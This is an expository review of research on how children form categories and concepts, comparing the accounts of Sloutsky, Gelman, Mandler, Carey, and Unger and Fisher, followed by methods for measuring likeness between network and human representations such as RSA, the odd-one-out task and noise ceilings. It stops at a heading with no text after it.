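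Children learn words for single features, such as *green* and *square*, after their first nouns. Green things form a sparse category, so to learn the word, a child must ignore everything about an object except its color. Knowing such words may then help with later learning. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) argues that rules are easier to learn when the relevant features are easy to name.

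For abstract concepts, the usual order is reversed and the word comes first. A child of two and a half may say *love*, *time* and *same*, but Sloutsky thinks she probably lacks the concepts. Nothing a child can see or hear is common to all instances of love and distinguishes them from everything else. At first, her word is little more than a placeholder. To learn the concept, she needs other people to direct her to the few features that matter, and a prefrontal cortex mature enough to keep her attention on them. Some scientific concepts are so sparse that she will also need explicit teaching.

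This is the most speculative step in the account, which Sloutsky himself calls a "rough sketch". He supports it with data on when children say the words, which can't show how they acquire the concepts. He calls categories like *love* "exceedingly sparse" but hasn't calculated the density of *love*, and as with cats, the result would depend on which features we count. Thill and Twomey (2016), in *What's on the Inside Counts*, discuss the possibility that people learn some abstract concepts, such as *beautiful*, partly from inner experience, including emotion. If a child's own feelings count as features, occasions of love may have a good deal in common for her, and compression could explain some of the learning that Sloutsky attributes to selection and teaching.

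Thill and Twomey's data give this idea only limited support. The researchers looked at when children begin to say several hundred common words. Words that are frequent and easy to picture came earlier, as did words for things that people can easily handle, but a word's pleasantness made no difference. However, adults rated the pleasantness, and their ratings may not reflect what the words mean to a two-year-old.

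### What children remember

In their fourth experiment, Kloos and Sloutsky asked what people hold in mind after learning a category. Twenty-six adults saw Ziblets that mostly had long tails, long wings and dark bodies, along with three other typical features. The Ziblets also followed a rule that those with many fingers had many buttons and those with few fingers had few buttons. Everyone saw the same kinds of creatures, but half of the participants heard both the rule and a description of the Ziblets' appearance, which Kloos and Sloutsky call the dense condition. The others heard only the rule, in the sparse condition.

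People then took a surprise memory test, in which they said whether they had seen each creature before. Some of the new creatures looked like Ziblets but broke the rule, while others followed the rule but looked quite different. Adults in the dense condition were more likely to think they had seen the new creatures that looked like Ziblets. Adults in the sparse condition were more likely to think they had seen the new ones that followed the rule, apparently because they had remembered the rule and not the creatures' appearance.

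Twenty-two children aged four and five took the same test. In both conditions they tended to accept the familiar-looking creatures, with a false alarm rate of 0.66, compared with 0.29 for the creatures that followed the rule. To check whether children understood the rule, Kloos and Sloutsky taught another 33 children and asked them to sort the creatures instead of remembering them. Those who had heard only the rule accepted 71% of the strange-looking creatures that followed it and 22% of the familiar-looking ones that broke it, so children of this age could use the rule when the task required it.

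Kloos and Sloutsky conclude that young children represent even sparse categories by appearance. This seems to me too strong a reading of the sorting results, because children who can sort by a rule must represent the rule somehow.

The memory test also favored appearance. A familiar-looking creature that broke the rule differed from the real Ziblets only in the relation between two numbers, while a strange-looking one differed in most of its visible features. Anyone who remembered the pictures well would therefore make more mistakes on the first kind. A more cautious conclusion is that learning the rule made adults remember less about how the Ziblets looked, but did not have this effect on children.

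Gao, Turner and Sloutsky (2024), in *The Role of Attention in Category Representation*, separate selective attention into two components, focusing on relevant information and filtering out irrelevant information. The children who sorted by the rule could focus on it, but the children in the memory test hadn't filtered out the rest.

The experiment is also a weaker test of density than its labels suggest. Both groups saw the same kinds of creatures, so the formula with its usual fixed weights gives both conditions the same density. The conditions differed in where the description directed people's attention.

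Two other studies that Sloutsky reviews are consistent with the memory results. In the first, Fisher and Sloutsky had people judge whether animals such as cats shared a property, then gave them a surprise memory test. Five-year-olds did much better than adults, who could hardly tell the cats they had seen from new ones. But adults were accurate when the animals were unfamiliar. It seems that adults who see a cat often register little more than that it is a cat. In the second study, children learned a rule for sorting artificial animals and applied it correctly. But when they had to guess which animal shared a hidden biological property with another, they ignored the rule and relied on appearance. They could sort by the category but did not yet reason with it, and reasoning is a large part of what separates a concept from a perceptual category.

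### Spread and selective attention

Sophia Deng and Sloutsky tested more directly how children divide their attention. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* (Stein and Pollak, 2026) describes the design. Four-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults learned to tell apart two species of aliens. One feature always identified the species, and the others usually did. The participants then classified aliens that had the always-reliable feature of one species but mostly features of the other. Four-year-olds were more likely to classify by the majority of features, while seven-year-olds and adults were more likely to classify by the always-reliable one.

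Stein and Pollak adapted this task to emotions, with 180 children aged five to ten. An alien called Wiggle felt either "binty" or "daxy", and the children could tell which from five cues, including its eyes, its mouth and whether it was at home or at school. One cue was always right, and the other four were right 75% of the time. The children completed 64 training trials with feedback, then eight trials in which the reliable cue conflicted with most of the others. Between the ages of five and eight, children became increasingly likely to follow the reliable cue.

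The younger children were not necessarily making a mistake by going with the majority of cues. At least four of the five cues agreed with the right answer on every training trial, so this strategy would have scored 100%, the same as using only the reliable cue. A more serious problem is that some children may have followed a single *unreliable* cue. They would have been right on 75% of the training trials and sided with the majority on about three quarters of the test trials, which would look like spread attention. Stein and Pollak sensibly guarded against this by repeating their analysis on the children who had learned best.

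Children can attend selectively to the wrong feature. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* describes a study in which children aged 8 to 12 did worse than adults because they kept sorting by one irrelevant feature. The same paper reports that in work by Minda, Desroches and Church, which included children as young as three, children learned rules about a single feature roughly as well as adults but did worse than adults on more complicated rules.

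The main objection to Sloutsky's account is that children may not prefer overall similarity at all. In *Developing Representations of Compound Stimuli*, Visser and Raijmakers (2012) tested adults and children aged 4 to 13 on categories that they could learn equally well from one feature or from many. If young children learn by overall similarity by default, they should have done so here. Instead, children used both one-feature and many-feature strategies, and both became more common with age. Visser and Raijmakers identified the strategies with a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers and allows for occasional slips, which matters because children are less consistent than adults.

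They also questioned what it means when a child uses many features. She might be responding to a general resemblance, or she might be checking each feature in turn, which should take longer. Visser and Raijmakers used response times to help tell these apart and concluded that the children were mostly checking features one at a time. On their view, children already use rules, including complicated ones, and become more efficient and consistent at using them as they develop.

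Sloutsky has a partial reply. Visser and Raijmakers first trained the participants on each feature separately so that limits on attention would matter less. This training is a form of supervision, which Sloutsky expects to encourage selection. Most of the age range was also well above four. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting preference for similarity than against the idea that four-year-olds struggle to find the relevant feature by themselves. But it does undermine the common practice of treating a child's use of many features as proof of compression.

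Studies disagree about how much effort it takes to sort by overall similarity. *Combination and Differentiation Theories of Categorization*, from 2025, cites a study in which people relied more on overall similarity when they had a second task to do, as expected if it takes less effort. It also cites later work by Wills and colleagues, who found that very few people truly sorted by overall similarity and that doing so was slower and more effortful. They argued that the usual analysis confuses sorting by overall similarity with sorting by one unexpected feature, an ambiguity that also affects the alien tasks. In the 2025 experiments, too, only a minority preferred overall similarity.

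Work from Sloutsky's own laboratory has also made the contrast between children and adults less sharp. *Development of selective attention in category learning* found that some young children do attend selectively, although adults adapt better to the task's demands. In *Plasticity of Categorization*, Deng and Sloutsky directed the attention of adults and four-year-olds to either the reliable feature or the others, and both groups learned to categorize as they had been trained. Training can therefore change four-year-olds' tendency to spread their attention, and an immature prefrontal cortex can't fully explain that tendency.

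Children who spread their attention across features take longer to find a rule, but they are better placed to notice when it changes. Spread attention also helps with what psychologists call a learning trap. An adult who decides early that a feature is useless stops looking at it, and so never finds out if the decision was wrong. Turner, Sloutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Consequences of mature cognitive control systems*, tracked the eye movements of adults and of children aged four and five, and found that the children were less prone to such traps. Using computer models, they attributed this partly to the children's poorer working memory and partly to a greater interest in learning about the features themselves.

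## Rival accounts of where children's concepts come from

Sloutsky thinks children begin with very little. They notice which features recur, their attention gradually becomes more selective, and other people talk to them. Many developmental psychologists think this is not enough to produce ideas such as *animal*, *agent* or *seven*, so children must begin with more. Susan Gelman thinks they begin with general expectations about kinds, Jean Mandler thinks infants have a second way of processing what they see, and Susan Carey thinks some concepts are innate. Layla Unger and Anna Fisher also explain concepts through learning, but they think psychologists have overlooked one of its main sources, the way words and things occur together.

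The longest-running dispute is about induction, here meaning the extension of a fact about one thing to another. A child who hears that one squirrel eats bugs may expect other squirrels to eat them too. Gelman's side thinks the child first identifies the animal as a squirrel and then reasons from that category, while Sloutsky's side thinks the child extends the fact to whatever seems most similar.

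### Names against looks

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether children draw inferences from appearance or from a shared category name. In one set of pictures, four-year-olds saw a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin than the tropical fish. The experimenter called them "fish", "dolphin" and "fish". She said that the first fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin pops above the water, then asked what the shark does. There were 20 such sets, some with animals and some with substances such as gold. Adults confirmed the resemblances, rating the look-alike pairs an average of 5.49 on a seven-point similarity scale, compared with 2.46 for the pairs that shared a name.

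The children chose by name 68% of the time. For a second group, the experimenter removed the conflict by calling the shark a "dolphin" as well, and children gave the expected answer 88% of the time. A third group, who saw only the shark and heard the question, were right 53% of the time, so children of this age did not already know the answers. Adults, who judged harder facts about things like birds' hearts, chose by name 86% of the time.

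Gelman and Markman argue that four-year-olds expect the members of a named kind to have more in common than they can see. In their view, children this young know too little science to have learned which hidden properties squirrels or diamonds share, yet they extend such properties between things that have the same name but look different. However, the averages hide the fact that most of the children had no clear preference. Only 37% chose by name on at least 15 of the 20 sets, and none chose by looks that consistently.

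The children may simply have matched the words, so Gelman and Markman also tried different names for the same kind, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Children still chose by category 63% of the time. Another group decided which colored dot to put on the third picture, a task where the category is irrelevant. They chose by category 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. Gelman and Markman conclude that children use the category only when it matters. But children who answered ordinary questions about the same pictures chose by category 68% of the time, and with 16 children in each group, the published statistics imply that a gap this size could easily be chance.

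A further experiment, in which Gelman and Markman asked about properties that depend on an object's size or form, such as weight, is more convincing. Category choices fell to 49%. Four of the 20 children still consistently went by the name, four went by looks, and the other twelve seemed not to know what to choose.

### The label as one more feature

Sloutsky and Fisher think a shared name has a simpler effect. To a young child, they argue, the word is part of what she perceives about an object, so two things called "fish" are more alike in the same way that two red things are. Their model, SINC (short for Similarity, Induction, Categorization), multiplies mismatches together, as Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model does:

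s = v^m · w^d.

Here *m* is the number of visible features on which two things differ, and *d* is 1 if their names differ and 0 if they are the same. The factors *v* and *w* lie between 0 and 1, and the smaller they are, the more a mismatch matters. The child picks each option in proportion to its similarity to the target.

Suppose *v* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.16. The shark differs from the tropical fish in four visible features but shares its name, so their similarity is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. It differs from the dolphin in one visible feature and in name, so their similarity is 0.7 × 0.16, or 0.11. The model therefore chooses the tropical fish 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.11) = 68% of the time, as the children did. Without names, it would choose the tropical fish only 26% of the time. If the experimenter calls the shark a dolphin, the model chooses the dolphin 95% of the time, somewhat above the 88% that Gelman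 and Markman found. These weights are invented, but they show that the children's 68% is not evidence against the model.

Some direct evidence also supports this account. *Conceptual influences on induction* (Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which young children judged two things to look more alike when they had the same name, while adults did not. It is not obvious why a name would change how a thing looks to children if it only told them the thing's category.

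The rabbits and bunnies are harder to explain with this model. If neither option has the same name as the target, *w* applies to both and cancels out, so the prediction falls back to 26%, far below the 63% that Gelman and Markman found. A defender of the model could reply that children often hear "bunny" and "rabbit" together and come to link the words without any idea of a shared kind. *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* examines this possibility.

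The questions about weight are also a problem, because a model that gives each feature a fixed importance produces the same answer whatever property the child is asked about. Sloutsky and Fisher could assume that the child attends to size when the question is about weight. But then the child already knows which features are relevant to which properties, which is some of the knowledge the model was supposed to leave out.

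The model also implies that children should choose by name less often when the look-alike is especially close. In Gelman and Markman's first study, however, the adults' similarity ratings did not reliably predict the children's choices. This is weak evidence because the study used only 20 sets, and *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* notes that Sloutsky and Fisher dispute how Gelman and Markman measured similarity.

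### Invented animals and hidden causes

Because real animals come with names and histories, *When Looks Are Everything* (Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher, 2007) used artificial ones. Ziblets had more fingers than buttons, Flurps had more buttons than fingers, and overall appearance did not show which was which. Four- and five-year-olds learned to sort the animals by this rule but ignored it when guessing at hidden properties. Nobody named the animals during the guessing, so children could not match words. They could not match a single feature either, because the rule was a relation between two numbers.

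Gelman and Sandra Waxman objected that these categories were not natural kinds. Their objection draws on psychological essentialism, the view that people believe a kind has a hidden cause that makes its members what they are. This view can be true even if biologists find no such cause. On this view, a child expects tigers to have the same insides because she thinks something inside them makes them tigers. She has no reason to expect such a cause in creatures that differ in their ratio of buttons to fingers.

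One argument for essentialism in children is that when they learn that one member of a natural kind has a hidden property, they expect other members to have it too. They also resist the idea that changing how something looks could change what it is. Tarlowski (2018), in *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences*, cites Keil's finding that five-year-olds do not believe anyone could turn a toy bird into a real one. Children also expect the insides of animals to be more alike than those of manufactured things. Gelman and her colleagues argue that parents do not teach children any of this.

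A child can expect hidden similarities without believing in a hidden cause. Gelman and Markman themselves suggested that children might notice how many visible features squirrels share and then expect them to share invisible ones too. A child could learn this from dense categories, and Sloutsky would have little reason to object. Keil's story of an animal that looks like one species but has the parents and insides of another is better evidence for essentialism because children have to set aside the animal's appearance, though mainly older children tended to do so.

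In *What's beyond looks?* (2007), Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher questioned whether the criticism of their Ziblets was principled or made up after the fact. Nobody had specified what makes a category natural enough, and adults did reason from the button rule. In 2013, Gelman and Natalie Davidson gave a more precise account. They told children that Ziblets were animals and Flurps were machines, with different habitats and with eyes or bolts on their antennae. With these descriptions, children chose by category 78% of the time, compared with 27.5% when Gelman and Davidson repeated the original experiment.

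But eyes and bolts are also much easier to notice than a ratio. In 2015, Sloutsky and colleagues separated the two changes, with 24 children in each group. The table shows how often four- and five-year-olds chose by category in their study and in Gelman and Davidson's.

| What children heard | Rule easy to notice | Rule hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and machines, with reasons | 78% | 27% |
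| No such explanation | 66% | 27.5% |

Sloutsky and colleagues estimated that making the rule easy to notice had a large effect on the children (1.86 standard deviations) and that explaining the categories had a small one (0.20). For adults, the explanation mattered more. The children could apply the difficult rule after training, so its difficulty does not explain why they otherwise failed to use it. In a separate test, 15 children practiced using the rule to guess hidden properties, with feedback, and then got 92% right.

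Explaining the categories had a small effect on average, but it seems to have added 12 points when the rule was easy to notice. This comparison matters most to Gelman's side, since a child can't reason from a category that she doesn't bring to mind. The scores being compared come from different laboratories, though, and the advantage disappears in a closer comparison. When Gelman and Davidson described Ziblets and Flurps as two types of animal, children scored 65.7%, the same as Sloutsky and colleagues found with no explanation.

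The 66% also doesn't clearly show that the children reasoned from categories. They could see that Ziblets had round teeth and Flurps had sharp ones, and they may just have matched the teeth. Tarlowski distinguishes *category-consistent* answers, which agree with the category, from *category-based* answers, which a person reaches by thinking about the category. Most of the evidence on both sides is about category-consistent answers.

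Tarlowski's own experiments avoid some of these difficulties by showing children photographs of real objects without naming them or pointing out any features. When children learned about something inside an animal, they extended it to an animal that looked different rather than to a toy that looked the same. They had no such general preference for real vehicles over toy ones, so they were not simply avoiding toys. This supports the view that children have an early concept of *animal* that goes beyond looks, but not that the concept is innate. In his earlier work, the children of biology experts distinguished real animals from toys in this way, while other children were as likely to extend a fact from a horse to a rocking horse as to another horse.

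Fisher and her colleagues have since widened the similarity account to include everything a child knows about an object, as well as how it looks. The wider version can explain more but is harder to test, because if "is alive" counts as a feature that two animals share, the account predicts nearly the same choices as Gelman's. Sutherland and Cimpian (2017) reply that the data offered for the new version give it little advantage over accounts based on categories. The age trend is less controversial. Badger and Shapiro tested children aged three to nine with more natural-looking invented creatures, and most reasoned from the categories by about age seven.

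### Mandler on what objects do

Mandler argues that concepts begin before children can talk and don't grow out of perceptual categories at all. In her account, infants learn what things look like automatically and unconsciously. By about six months they can tell male faces from female ones, and even adults, who do this easily, can't say what information they use. But appearance alone doesn't tell infants what a thing is or what to expect of it. To learn that, they have to pay attention to events, and they redescribe what they see in simpler terms. An animal, for example, becomes something that moves by itself and responds to other things at a distance.

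Mandler expects children's first concepts to be broad ones, such as *animal* and *vehicle*, because this description fits dogs, birds and fish equally well. Textbooks give the reverse order, in which children learn *dog* first and generalize later. Mandler adds that nobody has satisfactorily explained how a child gets from perceptual categories to concepts because, in her view, the transition never happens.

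Jean Mandler's main evidence comes from imitation studies. An experimenter gives a toy dog a drink and offers the infant a toy bird and a toy airplane. Infants tend to give the drink to the bird, even when the bird looks more like the airplane than like the dog. When the choice is between another dog and a cat, they are as likely to choose the cat as the dog. If they were going by overall resemblance, they would prefer the dog.

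Shutts and Spelke (2004), in *Straddling the perception–conception boundary*, find this suggestive but propose that infants may instead see the event as a "thing with eyes and varied texture" getting a drink, which would cover dogs, cats and birds but not airplanes. Katherine Nelson, in a commentary published with theirs, asks whether infants treat the toys as real things, as symbols or as both. This matters because a plastic dog doesn't move by itself, so an infant has to recognize it as an animal by how it looks, however she then uses the concept.

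The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf doubts that Mandler's two kinds of information are different. In *First thoughts*, he points out that an infant can see that an animal moves by itself, just as it can see that the animal has fur, so self-motion seems to reveal no more than fur does about what kind of thing the animal is. He proposes that a representation becomes a concept because of how people use it in inference, whatever information it contains. He also compares redescription to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that experience triggers simple concepts the mind was already prepared to have, rather than building them. If Weiskopf is right, Mandler hasn't explained where the meaning of *self-mover* comes from, and her view is closer to Carey's than it first appears.

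### Carey on what the senses can't express

Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues directly that similarity and attention are not enough. Her argument has four premises.

1. Young infants represent objects, agents and approximate numbers. For example, they keep track of the crackers in each of two buckets and use the amounts to decide which bucket to crawl to.
2. Nobody can express these ideas in terms of locations, paths, shapes and colors.
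3. Learning by association only yields more regularities in those same terms. A baby could learn that a shape that slides behind another shape usually reappears on the other side, but this is not yet the idea of an object that was there all along.
4. The only process Carey knows of that creates richer ideas depends on words or other external symbols, which young infants don't have.

Susan Carey concludes that infants start life with some conceptual equipment, which she calls *core cognition*. It has three systems, for objects, agents and number. She calls these systems *innate* because infants don't learn the mechanisms that pick out objects, agents and number, though they may still have to learn a great deal about particular objects or people.

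Carey also supports the conclusion with evidence from chicks and infants. Newly hatched chicks represent objects, which shows that evolution can build such a system, although she grants that this is indirect evidence about humans. In infants, several abilities appear together. By two months, babies have seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times but have rarely seen anything put into a container. Yet they begin to understand both at about the same age. Carey argues that if babies learned each regularity separately, they would understand the more common one first.

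Carey's second premise doesn't by itself show that a concept is innate. Her examples of words that nobody can define in perceptual terms include *dog* as well as *cause*, and she doesn't claim that *dog* is innate. Her argument therefore depends mostly on the last two premises, which in turn depend on nobody having found a suitable learning process. Researchers who build network models of conceptual development are trying to find one. The evidence on infants also mostly begins at two months for objects and five months for agents, and Carey agrees that this leaves a lot of time for learning.

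She does identify a real gap in theories of category learning. Psychologists who explain concepts by their features usually don't explain where the features came from. Adults judge how typical a bird is from features such as flying, laying eggs and nesting in trees, but *lays eggs* is hardly a simpler idea than *bird*. The same problem arises for the concept of density.

One study of how infants count objects supports Carey more than Mandler. In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu reports that ten-month-olds did not work out that a cup perched on a shoe was two objects, and they made the same mistake with a duck and a car. They succeeded if they saw one of the two move separately, while twelve-month-olds succeeded without seeing any movement. This suggests that infants have a general idea of an object before they can use more specific kinds to decide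 how many objects there are. But Mandler thinks infants can tell animals, such as ducks, from vehicles, such as cars, at seven months. Perhaps ten-month-olds have both concepts but can't yet use them to decide how many objects there are, in which case the concepts are rather limited.

Core cognition doesn't include concepts such as *seven* or *electron*. To explain how children acquire them, Carey proposes a process she calls *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In her best-known example, a child first memorizes "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, which serve as placeholders until she learns what they mean. Over many months the child learns the meaning of "one", then "two", then "three", helped by an innate ability to keep track of a few objects. Eventually she notices that each number word means one more than the word before it, and she applies this to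 the rest of the list.

The last step is difficult because three number words fit many patterns, including one in which the list starts again after ten. A child who extends the list correctly seems to need some idea of "one more, without end" already. Even so, Carey and Sloutsky agree here more than their general positions suggest. Both think that children learn the words for some concepts first, when those words mean almost nothing to them, but they disagree about what children can draw on to give the words meaning.

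### Words and things that occur together

Unger and Fisher (2021), in *The emergence of richly organized semantic knowledge from simple statistics*, agree that looking at and handling objects is not enough, but for different reasons. Children know that chickens go with eggs, although the two share no features. They also use words like *fun*, which refer to nothing they can see or touch. People born blind organize the meanings of words such as *peer* and *glance* much as sighted people do.

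Unger and Fisher propose that children also learn from what occurs together, in speech and in the world. A child who keeps hearing "chicken" near "egg" links the two directly. She may seldom hear "apple" near "spaghetti", but she hears both near "eat", which gives her a basis for grouping them as foods. Suppose she hears "apple" eight times near "eat" and four times near "juicy", "spaghetti" six times near "eat", and "car" nine times near "drive". As vectors of counts for "eat", "juicy" and "drive", *apple* is (8, 4, 0), *spaghetti* is (6, 0, 0) and *car* is (0, 0, 9). Apple and spaghetti then have a cosine of 0.89, even though the child has never heard them together, and apple and car have a cosine of 0.

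Much of the evidence comes from computer models that learn from recorded language in roughly this way. They reproduce many human patterns, such as people's tendency to recognize "apple" as a word faster after "juicy" than after "furry". Some of these models learned from speech to children, which shows that the information is available to children but not that they use it. Unger and Fisher say that many of the models were never meant to describe how children learn.

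The account also explains relations between concepts better than the concepts themselves. From the words that occur around "chicken", a child could learn that chickens are like pigeons without having any idea what a pigeon is. Words that occur in similar contexts can also differ in a crucial respect, as *hot* and *cold* do. Still, co-occurrence could supply some of the knowledge that Gelman thinks children start with. A child who often hears that animals eat, sleep and get sick has heard a good deal about what animals have in common, even if nobody was trying to teach her.

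### Observations that would separate the accounts

The standard induction task can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect names and looks to influence children. A better test would show children two groups that are equally easy to notice, only one of which is a kind. One group might be a species whose members share a clear mark on their antennae, and the other a team whose members wear the same badge. If children who learn that an animal has a certain hidden organ expect to find it in the rest of the species but not in the rest of the team, attention can't be the whole explanation. Researchers would also have to ask the children which animals play together, to check that they had noticed the badges.

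Testing whether children rely on labels or on co-occurrence requires a different comparison. Children often hear "cat" and "dog" together, though the words name different kinds of animal. Other pairs of words name the same kind but rarely occur together. If children extend a hidden property because they have heard the words together, they should do so more readily from cats to dogs than between things called by two names for the same kind. Gelman would predict the reverse, provided that the children know what both names mean.

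To test Mandler's view, Shutts and Spelke suggest keeping an object's looks the same and changing its history. They describe an experiment by Susan Johnson and her colleagues in which 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a faceless object if it had responded to a person, but not if it had merely moved and beeped. In a version of the drinking task, infants might offer a drink to a shapeless toy only if they had earlier seen it act like an animal. This result would rule out the explanation that infants rely on eyes and texture. It would not satisfy Weiskopf, since the infants would have seen the toy move, but it would show that they use what they saw to infer something they had not seen.

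Carey's account is the hardest to test, because researchers cannot raise an infant without exposure to objects. It would lose support if more sensitive experiments found that infants understand common events well before rare ones. Carey also claims that no available learning process leads from sights and sounds alone to a concept of objects. A learner that started with only sights and sounds would undermine that claim if it came to treat hidden objects as still existing, even in kinds of events it had rarely encountered. Whether infants learn the same way would still be unknown.

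## How likeness between a network and a person is measured

A network might represent a dog as a list of 2,000 numbers. Researchers can't read out a person's representation of a dog as such a list, and even if they could, its first entry would have no reason to match the network's first entry. They therefore compare relations between representations. If people judge dogs to be more like cats than like trucks, researchers check whether the network's vector for a dog is also closer to its vector for a cat than to its vector for a truck. Representational likeness is the degree to which two systems represent the same things as similar, so the systems don't need to have any parts in common.

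### Comparing two tables of similarities

The most common method is representational similarity analysis, or RSA, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) considers comparison across systems perhaps its most powerful use, since the same procedure works for two people, two species, or a brain and a network. It has four steps:

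1. Show both systems the same items.
2. For each system, measure how similar every pair of items is. For people this might come from ratings or brain activity, and for a network from the cosine between its vectors at some layer.
3. List the similarities in the same order for both systems. With *n* items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
4. Correlate the two lists.

Take four items, a dog, a cat, a truck and a bus, with invented similarities for the six pairs.

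| Pair | People | Network | Rank, people | Rank, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| truck–bus | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| dog–truck | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| dog–bus | 0.15 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
| cat–truck | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| cat–bus | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the pairs. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *m* is the number of pairs,

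ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)].

Four pairs differ by one rank, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. The similarity between the dog and the bus is much higher for the network than for people (0.40 against 0.15), but this barely affects the score, because the pair moves up only one rank. An ordinary correlation of the raw numbers gives 0.93. Researchers also have to choose a layer and a measure of similarity, so a network doesn't have a single RSA score.

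Four items are far too few for a real study. There are 24 ways to match the network's four items to the human ones, and two of them give a correlation of 0.89, so a score this high would come up by chance one time in twelve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study of human and monkey brains that used 92 pictures, which make 4,186 pairs.

### Sorting by kind or by fur and metal

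Two networks can group items by different properties and still match human similarity judgments equally well. Dogs and cats are animals with fur, and trucks and buses are vehicles made of metal. Suppose that a *kind* network gives two items a similarity of 0.9 if they are both animals or both vehicles, and 0.1 otherwise. A *material* network gives them 0.9 if they are both furry or both metal, and 0.1 otherwise. The two networks produce identical similarity tables, and each table has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human one. Adding thousands of photographs of ordinary dogs and buses wouldn't distinguish the networks.

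A single unusual item would separate the two networks' scores. If the bus had a coat of fake fur and people's judgments stayed the same, the kind network would still score 0.83, but the material network would group the bus with the dog and the cat, and its score would fall to −0.10. Real people might find a furry bus slightly more like a dog, so actual results would be less tidy, but whether the score could be used to distinguish the two networks would still depend on the choice of items.

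### The odd-one-out task

Asking people to rate every pair is impractical with a large set of objects, and it assumes that different people use the rating scale in the same way. In the odd-one-out task, people instead see three objects and choose the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, used this task with uncaptioned photographs of 1,854 objects. The collection, called THINGS, had about 1.45 million usable judgments then and has since grown to 4.7 million, which is still less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

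The third object gives a context for comparing the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the table is replaced with wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead. They could also pair the tomato with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both.

Zheng and colleagues describe each object by a list of numbers, none of them negative, and calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products:

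Sᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢf · xⱼf,

where *f* runs over the dimensions. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j* when the third object is *k* is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Suppose the model has three dimensions, *animal*, *vehicle* and *outdoors*, and the dog is (1.5, 0, 0.5), the cat (1.5, 0, 0) and the truck (0, 1.5, 1). The similarities are 2.25 for dog and cat, 0.5 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck. The model predicts that 78% of people will choose the truck as the odd one out, 14% the cat and 8% the dog.

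The program learns the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with 90 columns of random numbers and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of all the numbers that pushes a value to zero unless it helps to predict choices. Forty-nine columns remained, and a typical object had values above zero in only 14 of them. Researchers then name each column by looking at which objects score highest in it. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) reports dimensions that include being animate, being food, being a tool, being made of metal or wood, and having a coarse pattern. So people apparently judge similarity partly by material, which is another reason the material network could do well.

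The number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit from different random starts, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, and about 39 of them matched closely between any two runs. Ramidi and Scharp describe an analysis of 4.7 million judgments that produced 66 dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues criticize the original method for using an arbitrary cutoff to discard dimensions. Their own method estimates how uncertain each value is and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects clearly have some of it. The dimensions are a useful summary of people's choices, but they don't show that anyone stores 49 or 66 numbers per object.

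The model also simplifies context by giving tomato and milk the same similarity in every triplet. The third object changes only which other pairs that pair is compared with. A fixed similarity can't represent how knives and guns become more alike when people think of them as weapons.

### Noise ceilings

People often disagree about the odd one out. If 15 of 25 people choose the hammer, a model that predicts the hammer is right 60% of the time, and no other answer would score higher. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given such disagreement.

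To estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets. After quality checks, 614 triplets had at least 20 answers, and on average 67.3% of people gave the most popular one. The 49-dimension model predicted 63.7% of answers. Guessing would get 33.3%, so the model covered about nine tenths of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. The true ceiling is probably a little lower than 67.3%, because chance inflates the leading answer's share in a small sample. Even if all three answers were equally popular in the population, one of them would get at least 9 of 25 votes, or 36%.

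The best vectors derived from text reached only 49% on this test. But one set of text vectors sorted objects into 23 categories with 84.6% accuracy, the same as the 49 dimensions. A system can evidently group objects well without matching people's judgments of finer similarities.

RSA scores need a similar correction, because brain recordings are noisy. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) divides the correlation between two animals by a measure of how well each animal's data agree with themselves:

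corrected score = r(A, B) / √[r(A, A′) · r(B, B′)],

where A and A′ are separate samples from the same animal. If two animals correlate at 0.6 and each correlates with itself at 0.8, the corrected score is 0.75. The agreement between animals then provides a standard for judging a model.

A corrected score can be high even when a network predicts little of the total variance. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) discusses a report that language networks predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. In three of the four datasets, the explainable variance was only 4 to 10% of the total.

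A model can also fit one set of answers too well. In a commentary published with the article, Nisheeth Srivastava, Anjali Sifar and Narayanan Srinivasan point out that people often answer differently when they take the same test again. A model that matches the first set of answers almost perfectly must do worse on the second. When accuracy is near its ceiling, researchers therefore need another way to choose between models.

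### The objection from shared mechanism

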